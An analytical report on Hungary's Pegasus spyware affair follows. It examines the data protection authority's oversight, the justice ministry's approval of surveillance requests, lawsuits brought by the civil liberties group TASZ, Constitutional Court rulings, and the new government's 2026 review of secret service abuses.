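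Péterfalvi's own article shows how these limits work in practice. In 2016 and 2017, NAIH tested the Special Service's methods in 34 simulated operations ordered by a fictional agency. The service's staff had to write the official record of each test, normally NAIH's job, so that NAIH would not see anything the law forbade it to know. In Budapest, Péterfalvi cited this audit as evidence of strong oversight. The audit was unusual and useful, but it ended in February 2017, before Hungary bought Pegasus.

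TASZ is also right about the Strasbourg standard. NAIH asked whether the service had justified its request under the National Security Act. That law is less demanding than the 2016 judgment, which requires strict necessity, so an operation could pass all 13 tests and still violate the Convention.

As another test, the committee's chair, Jeroen Lenaers, asked Péterfalvi whether the authorities had charged any of the some 95 people, as one would expect if they had really threatened national security. The record contains no answer. Panyi told the committee that neither he nor the other targeted journalists and media owners he knew of had faced charges as a result. The lack of known charges does not prove that the surveillance was unjustified, because the services also gather intelligence unrelated to crime. But if any cases had led to charges, Péterfalvi could easily have said so, and that would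 have strengthened his finding considerably.

TASZ's doubts about NAIH's independence are a weaker objection to this finding. The prime minister nominates NAIH's president for a nine-year term, and the head of state can refuse the nominee only in exceptional cases. Hungary also ended the previous data protection commissioner's term early when it created NAIH, which the EU's Court of Justice ruled unlawful. But the law forbids anyone to instruct NAIH, and Péterfalvi said that he could lose his post only for deliberately lying in office. TASZ's doubts don't show that he misjudged the files, but they make it harder to take his conclusions on trust, as outsiders must because the files are secret.

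### The power to declassify

NAIH could have done more for the people affected than any other authority, because only NAIH can review whether the state has classified data lawfully and order the data's release. In its *Report of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), which covers 2021, NAIH described this power, called secrecy supervision, as its strongest and mentioned the Pegasus investigation when discussing it.

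Only NAIH can start such a review. Parliament extended the power in 2015, after the Constitutional Court ruled that people seeking information of public interest must have a way to get its classification examined. If someone sues for such information and the state replies that it is secret, the court must ask NAIH to review the classification and suspend the case until NAIH decides. According to Remport and Vissy, people who want to see classified data about themselves have no effective way to obtain a review. They can complain, but they cannot go to court if NAIH declines to act, or if it carries out a review and leaves the data secret. Only a body that NAIH has ordered to declassify its data can go to court.

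TASZ asked NAIH how often it had ordered declassification for individuals. NAIH's answer showed that it had never done so to protect a private interest, which in TASZ's reading means an unlawful restriction of someone's fundamental rights. If the procedure were a practical remedy for people under surveillance, one would expect at least one success in ten years of secrecy supervision. The lack of one doesn't prove that any particular file should have been made public, since many surveillance files contain real secrets and NAIH may have had good grounds each time.

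The Pegasus case gave NAIH an obvious opportunity to consider whether telling a particular journalist that a service had watched him in 2019 would still cause harm. NAIH had the files, and some of the surveillance had ended years earlier. Péterfalvi said that NAIH had checked whether the services had classified the data correctly, but he reported no order to release any of it.

### Who signed the permissions?

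Judit Varga had acknowledged that her state secretary, Pál Völner, signed the permissions in her place. This directly affects NAIH's finding, because a permission signed by the wrong person could be unlawful even under Hungarian law. NAIH asked whether the right person had submitted each application, but none of its 13 questions covered who had signed the permission.

TASZ sued the Justice Ministry for information about its approvals. The results, which TASZ and its partners presented to the European Parliament's committee, showed that state secretaries had exercised the minister's power between 2017 and 2021. The period also covers Varga's predecessor, László Trócsányi, who was minister when Panyi's and Brigitta Csikász's phones were first infected. The ministry said there was no explicit delegation, and no formal decision showed how a minister chose who would sign.

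Hüttl explained that the ministry's internal rules allow two state secretaries to stand in when the minister is ill, abroad or otherwise unavailable. Given the number of applications, he thought they had probably made most of the decisions. In his view, the practice had no legal basis because parliament had never authorised it. Panyi thought this could mean that every permission the minister had not signed was open to challenge.

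The argument is plausible, but it depends on facts that are still secret. A state secretary may lawfully have stood in for an absent minister on some days. Checking this would require comparing each signed permission with the minister's whereabouts, which NAIH has not reported doing. Committee members also raised leaked recordings in which Völner, by then on trial for alleged corruption, reportedly complained that he had been scapegoated for the scandal. The recordings might help explain why he signed the permissions, but they do not show whether he was allowed to.

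### What the approval figures can prove

The lawsuit also revealed that the services submitted 6,129 new requests between January 2017 and July 2021, although the European Parliament's record extends the period to the end of September. Either way, that is about five every working day. The ministry refused to say how many requests it had rejected or how many extensions the services had sought, saying the figures were classified.

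In 2026 the Justice Ministry reported 18,906 approvals and 50 refusals over the previous 16 years. Ministers or their deputies rejected about one request in 380, or roughly three a year. TASZ's statement that the minister had granted every request was slightly wrong, but its larger point about the approval rate was right.

A high approval rate alone does not prove that nobody examined the requests. The services know what the ministry expects and may send only their strongest cases, or withdraw a weak one before the minister can refuse it. Moving the decision to judges might not change the rate, because Hungarian judges have a record of refusing nothing. The figures count permissions rather than people, and do not show how many permissions involved Pegasus.

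The minister had 72 hours to decide, received several requests a day and did not know which technology the service would use. NAIH had warned in 2016 that nobody could review so many cases in depth. Under those conditions, 50 refusals in 16 years look more like a sign of routine approval than of careful selection of requests by the services. The figure is not evidence of whether the permission to watch any one of TASZ's clients was justified.

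### TASZ's seven cases at NAIH

NAIH's general investigation could not give TASZ's clients an answer, because that type of inquiry is meant to find systemic problems and can lead to at most a recommendation. TASZ therefore started another type of procedure for each of the seven clients. TASZ explained that this procedure requires NAIH to rule on the individual case. The client has a right to see the file, within the limits of secrecy, and can challenge the decision in court.

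NAIH official Anita Román told the European Parliament's committee in February 2023 that several people had applied since the general investigation and that NAIH had already decided some of their cases. She did not name the applicants or describe the results. Her colleague Tamás Bendik said that anyone dissatisfied could go to court. Péterfalvi added that the court could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. That route seems doubtful, because he had himself written that national security lies outside EU law.

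Neither NAIH nor TASZ appears to have published the outcomes of the seven cases or reported a court ruling on any of them. The clients probably gained nothing of substance, since TASZ's submission in *Brejza* three years later reported no redress for any of the seven.

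## What have the lawsuits achieved, before and after the 2026 change of government?

TASZ's lawsuits have revealed new facts about how surveillance works in Hungary and won an important ruling from the Constitutional Court. But on 1 December 2026, TASZ said its clients in surveillance cases had never received any meaningful information about what the state had done to them.

TASZ had expected to lose most of the cases. In July 2026, Hüttl and Szabó wrote that TASZ brought the cases to piece together how the system works, document violations and preserve facts for a later inquiry and reform. TASZ had said much the same when it announced the proceedings in January 2022, so this is more than an excuse for defeat. The suit against the Justice Ministry served that purpose well by revealing who had really been signing the permissions. The suits against the secret services have been harder, because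 a service doesn't have to admit that it holds any data about the person suing it.

### How a service can refuse to answer

Under Hungary's Information Act, anyone can request access to their personal data from any body that may hold it. The body may refuse if refusal is indispensable for national security and proportionate to that aim. To see classified personal data, the person also needs permission from whoever classified it and must sign a confidentiality statement. The classifier must refuse permission if disclosure would harm the public interest that the classification protects. The classifier has to give reasons for a refusal, and the person can challenge it in court.

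Section 48(1) of the National Security Act lets the head of a secret service refuse an access request to protect national security or other people's rights. The Budapest Regional Court has interpreted this to cover cases where the service holds nothing. People who ask may therefore receive the same letter whether or not the service has a file on them.

That refusal also blocks the next steps. According to TASZ, the courts require confirmation that classified data exist before a person can apply for permission to see them. Remport and Vissy add that people who suspect unlawful surveillance cannot sue over it, because they have no proof that a service handled their data. Forensic traces of Pegasus do not identify the agency that used it.

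By TASZ's count, the Constitution Protection Office received 270 requests for classified personal data between 2018 and May 2022 and granted none. Some requests probably came from people the office had never watched, and some refusals may have been justified. Still, refusing all 270 looks more like a blanket policy than a series of individual decisions.

### Two years to a judgment

The best-documented lawsuit began with a person, unnamed in the published documents, who said that someone had hacked two of their phones with Pegasus. On 21 December 2021 the applicant asked the Constitution Protection Office who had classified their personal data, and when the classification began and would end. The applicant also asked the office to say so if it held no classified data about them, and for permission to see any it did hold.

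On 6 January 2022 the service refused to provide the information, citing section 48(1) and giving no further explanation. It never ruled on the request for permission.

The applicant sued, and the courts spent more than a year deciding which judges should hear the case. The Budapest Regional Court rejected the civil suit because the applicant had also brought an administrative one. An appeal court disagreed but thought the case belonged to the administrative judges, who said they had no jurisdiction. In March 2023 the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, assigned the case to the administrative judges.

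The choice mattered because, as TASZ pointed out, a civil court can order a service to answer, and the losing side can appeal. In this case the administrative court could at most annul the refusal, and neither side could bring an ordinary appeal.

The court ruled in favour of the service. The applicant's lawyer received the judgment on 21 December 2023, exactly two years after the original request. The court said it could check only whether the service had followed the proper procedure and cited the right provision, not whether the security risk was real. It accepted that the service's operational records must stay secret, and that even revealing whether the service held data about someone would give outsiders insight into its work.

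The court nevertheless declared the refusal strictly necessary and proportionate. It is hard to see how the court could know this without examining the reason for it.

### The argument against blanket refusals

In a February 2024 complaint to the Constitutional Court, Hüttl (2024) distinguished between two security interests. A service may have a specific reason to watch someone, such as a suspicion of terrorism. In every case, it also has a general interest in preventing outsiders from working out its operations from its answers.

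Hüttl argued that if a service never had a genuine reason to watch a person, keeping the file secret only hides the abuse. The general interest couldn't justify every refusal either, because a few individual answers would not expose the service's records. As long as most people received a reply that neither confirmed nor denied anything, nobody could find a pattern in the rest. The service should therefore have to show why answering a particular request would do harm. Hüttl added that parliament could not have thought every answer endangered the country, since it had allowed people to submit access requests to the secret services.

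The services have a real reason not to answer every request. If they told everyone they were not watching that no file existed, a refusal would reveal surveillance, and a foreign agent could find out by asking. Hüttl's solution works only if the services rarely answer. He accepted that set criteria must determine who gets an answer, and his argument suggests that the main criterion should be signs of abuse. But judges could hardly confirm abuse without reading the services' secret files, so the solution depends on their being able and willing to read them.

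Hüttl also had a precedent in a 2014 Constitutional Court ruling, which held that the head of a service may not refuse information at will and that courts must review whether the security grounds for a refusal are well founded. The Regional Court quoted the first part and left out the second.

### The decision of 13 May 2025

In decision IV/518/2024, five judges of the Constitutional Court (Alkotmánybíróság) annulled the Regional Court's judgment. They found that it violated the right to the protection of personal data, which entitles people to know who uses their data, where, when and for what purpose.

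The 2014 ruling had rested on freedom of information, and the judges now applied the same standard to personal data. They accepted that national security can justify secrecy. But under section 48(1) a service *may* refuse, so the head of the service has to weigh the circumstances of each case rather than refuse automatically whenever there is a security interest. If the applicant sues, the court must examine whether the refusal was necessary and proportionate in that case, because checking the legal basis alone gives no protection against an arbitrary decision.

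The judges stated that the annulment creates no direct obligation to give the applicant access to the data, and section 48(1) remains in force. They did not specify how much the service must tell the applicant about its reasons. A court could examine those reasons and find the refusal justified without the applicant learning anything new.

The judges did not decide whether such cases belong in a civil or an administrative court. They noted an earlier ruling that the constitution does not require either one, which weakens TASZ's objection to the administrative route.

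The decision still removes the main reason the applicant lost, and TASZ's other clients can rely on it if a service refuses them under the same section. Neither the courts nor TASZ appears to have published the result of a rehearing. Given TASZ's December 2026 statement, any new judgment had probably not given the applicant a useful answer by then.

### A file that stayed secret

On 2 September 2025, in case IV/825/2025, a different panel of the Constitutional Court rejected another complaint Hüttl had filed against the Constitution Protection Office. The case almost certainly does not involve Pegasus. The order does not mention spyware, and the dispute was already in court in 2019, two years before the leak. The original ten-year classification was due to end in 2023, so the classification probably began around 2013, well before Hungary bought Pegasus. The applicant also said that a court,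 not the justice minister, had authorised the surveillance.

But the case shows what a Pegasus client might face after getting past section 48(1). The applicant knew that a classified file existed and had its number. The service refused permission to see it, and the courts upheld the refusal. The Kúria held that a service must refuse if disclosure would harm the interest that the classification protects. The Kúria considered the applicant adequately protected because judges can read the classified data.

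In October 2023, about two months before the classification was due to expire, the service extended it to the end of 2032. The applicant asked again in April 2024, arguing that the extension had changed the situation. The service declined to consider the request because it had already decided the same matter, and the Regional Court agreed.

The Constitutional Court found no constitutional issue that it needed to examine. It said that people may ask for classified data about themselves, but that this does not entitle them to permission. Like the Regional Court, it said that the classification could be reviewed through secrecy supervision. Only NAIH can start that procedure, so it is of little help to the applicant.

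The May decision therefore helps people find out whether a service holds data, but does much less to help them see the data.

### Beauduin's win and the first civil suit of its kind

Adrien Beauduin has come closest to an answer. According to the PEGA Coalition, an anti-spyware group that includes TASZ, a first-instance court ordered a national security agency to disclose whether it had processed his personal data. The coalition called the ruling a rare breakthrough but did not name the agency or give the date. There is no public sign that the ruling was appealed or that the agency has answered.

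No Hungarian authority has publicly confirmed holding surveillance data on any particular TASZ client, so a confirmation would be valuable. A denial would be less conclusive because the ruling appears to bind only one agency, and another could have been behind the attack.

TASZ has also started a suit that goes beyond access to data. In case 36.P.23.404/2025, the Budapest Regional Court is to examine whether a person's classified data was handled lawfully. According to Remport and Vissy, this is the only suit so far in which a Hungarian civil court examines that question for data presumed to come from secret surveillance. The word "presumed" suggests that the claimant still lacks official confirmation of the surveillance. TASZ has not said publicly which client or service is involved, and there appears to be no judgment yet.

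### What TASZ asked of the new government

The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, promised in its election programme to investigate the Pegasus affair, make every detail public, and disclose all politically motivated surveillance ordered since 2010. Magyar became prime minister in 2026, and in May he dismissed four heads of the civilian and military secret services.

TASZ called the promise a correct and necessary first step, but wanted the law changed as well. Remport and Vissy's paper of May 2026 set out its main demands:

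- Judges should authorise surveillance, with the safeguards against routine approval that TASZ had proposed in *Brejza*, plus decisions by panels.
- People should be able to learn about past surveillance once this no longer harms national security. The services could inform them unprompted or on request, and would have to examine the merits of each case before refusing.
- Courts should take over secrecy supervision from NAIH, with the power to declassify material from unlawful operations.

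Judicial authorisation would come too late for the seven clients, but the other two demands could help them directly. A further proposal, that courts hear people who have no clear evidence that a service holds their data, could also help them directly. The judge could read the classified files without necessarily showing them to the applicant. This seems a sensible compromise, since it would solve the problem of proof without opening the services' records to anyone who asks.

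TASZ proposed an inquiry into past abuses, with people delegated by the courts, and perhaps civil society, serving alongside politicians. It also proposed that victims receive information and an apology, and that the state consider financial compensation.

TASZ also wanted rules to stop a parliamentary majority from paralysing the National Security Committee. It asked that only bodies established by law carry out secret service work, because it believed informal groups had done some of the spying before the 2026 election.

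### Panyi and the services' new leaders

In Szabolcs Panyi's TASZ-backed lawsuit, the Constitution Protection Office again refused him access to material about himself, this time under leadership appointed by the new government. Népszava's *Panyi Szabolcs kikérte a róla szóló megfigyelési anyagokat, de nem járt sikerrel* (2026) reported the refusal on 12 August, citing a Facebook post by Panyi.

He had also written to the Constitution Protection Office and the Information Office on 31 July to ask who had watched him over the past decade, on whose orders, by what means and why. In his letter to the Information Office, he also described the crimes he suspected and asked how it would investigate them. Neither service replied by the short deadline he had set, 6 August, and according to TASZ he still had no answer on 1 December.

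Panyi said his own sources had told him informally that a paid agent had gathered information on an article he was working on in autumn 2025. This alleged operation took place long after the Pegasus infections of 2019. He also said government sources had told him that the services had a strong reflex to protect the institution and its current and former staff.

That may be part of the explanation, but Section 48(1) also still allowed the new leaders to refuse, as it had their predecessors. It did not require them to, so they could have given Panyi at least a partial answer without waiting for a reform.

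### The report of December 2026

In late 2026 the government prepared a report on how its predecessor had used the secret services against political opponents, and Magyar said it would be public within days. TASZ responded on 1 December that publishing a report was not enough. According to Magyar Hírlap's *A TASZ szerint az érintetteknek is tudniuk kell* (2026), TASZ wanted the state to tell each person, including those who still did not know they had been watched, why it had watched them, what data it had collected, who had seen the data and how they had used it. TASZ said victims could seek redress in court only once they had this information. It also warned against using the process to settle political scores.

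The next day, Gazda (2026) reported in *Telex* that the Constitution Protection Office's operational directors had lost their posts. Internal inquiries at the services had raised suspicions of crime in several cases, and some had led to criminal complaints.

Magyar presented the findings on 4 December. ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026) reported that the review found 40 cases that might have legal consequences. Journalists, influencers and politicians may have been among the targets. Magyar accused the Constitution Protection Office of systematically abusing its power and collecting information without authorisation. He said the service had watched him, his relatives and the organisers of his party's demonstrations. He also called for the services to be rebuilt, according to Mediapool's *Орбан е използвал разузнавателните служби за политически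 цели* (2026).

The public cannot yet check these claims because the document remains classified. B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026) described it as an interim report that parliament had received earlier that week. The government plans to publish only details that do not endanger national security, after the National Security Committee has discussed the report. Magyar is also an interested party, as both an alleged victim and the main opponent of the people he accuses. Fidesz denied that anyone had broken the law, according to RTL's *Magyar Péter* (2026). It had also defended the use of Pegasus as lawful, but that defence would fail if the services had collected information without authorisation.

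None of these accounts of the report mentions Pegasus. They describe operations against Tisza, including a failed attempt to use invented testimony to link the party to Ukrainian intelligence. The report also covers preparations for a Hungarian military mission to Chad.

The review may not have gone back far enough to include the known Pegasus infections, which date from 2018 to 2021. On 1 December the politician Gábor Vona urged Magyar not to limit it to the last two years (Karóczkai 2026, *Vona Gábor Magyar Péternek*). His request is only weak evidence of the review's scope, and some of the 40 cases could still involve the spyware. By 4 December the government had not given the public the full account of the Pegasus affair that Tisza had promised.
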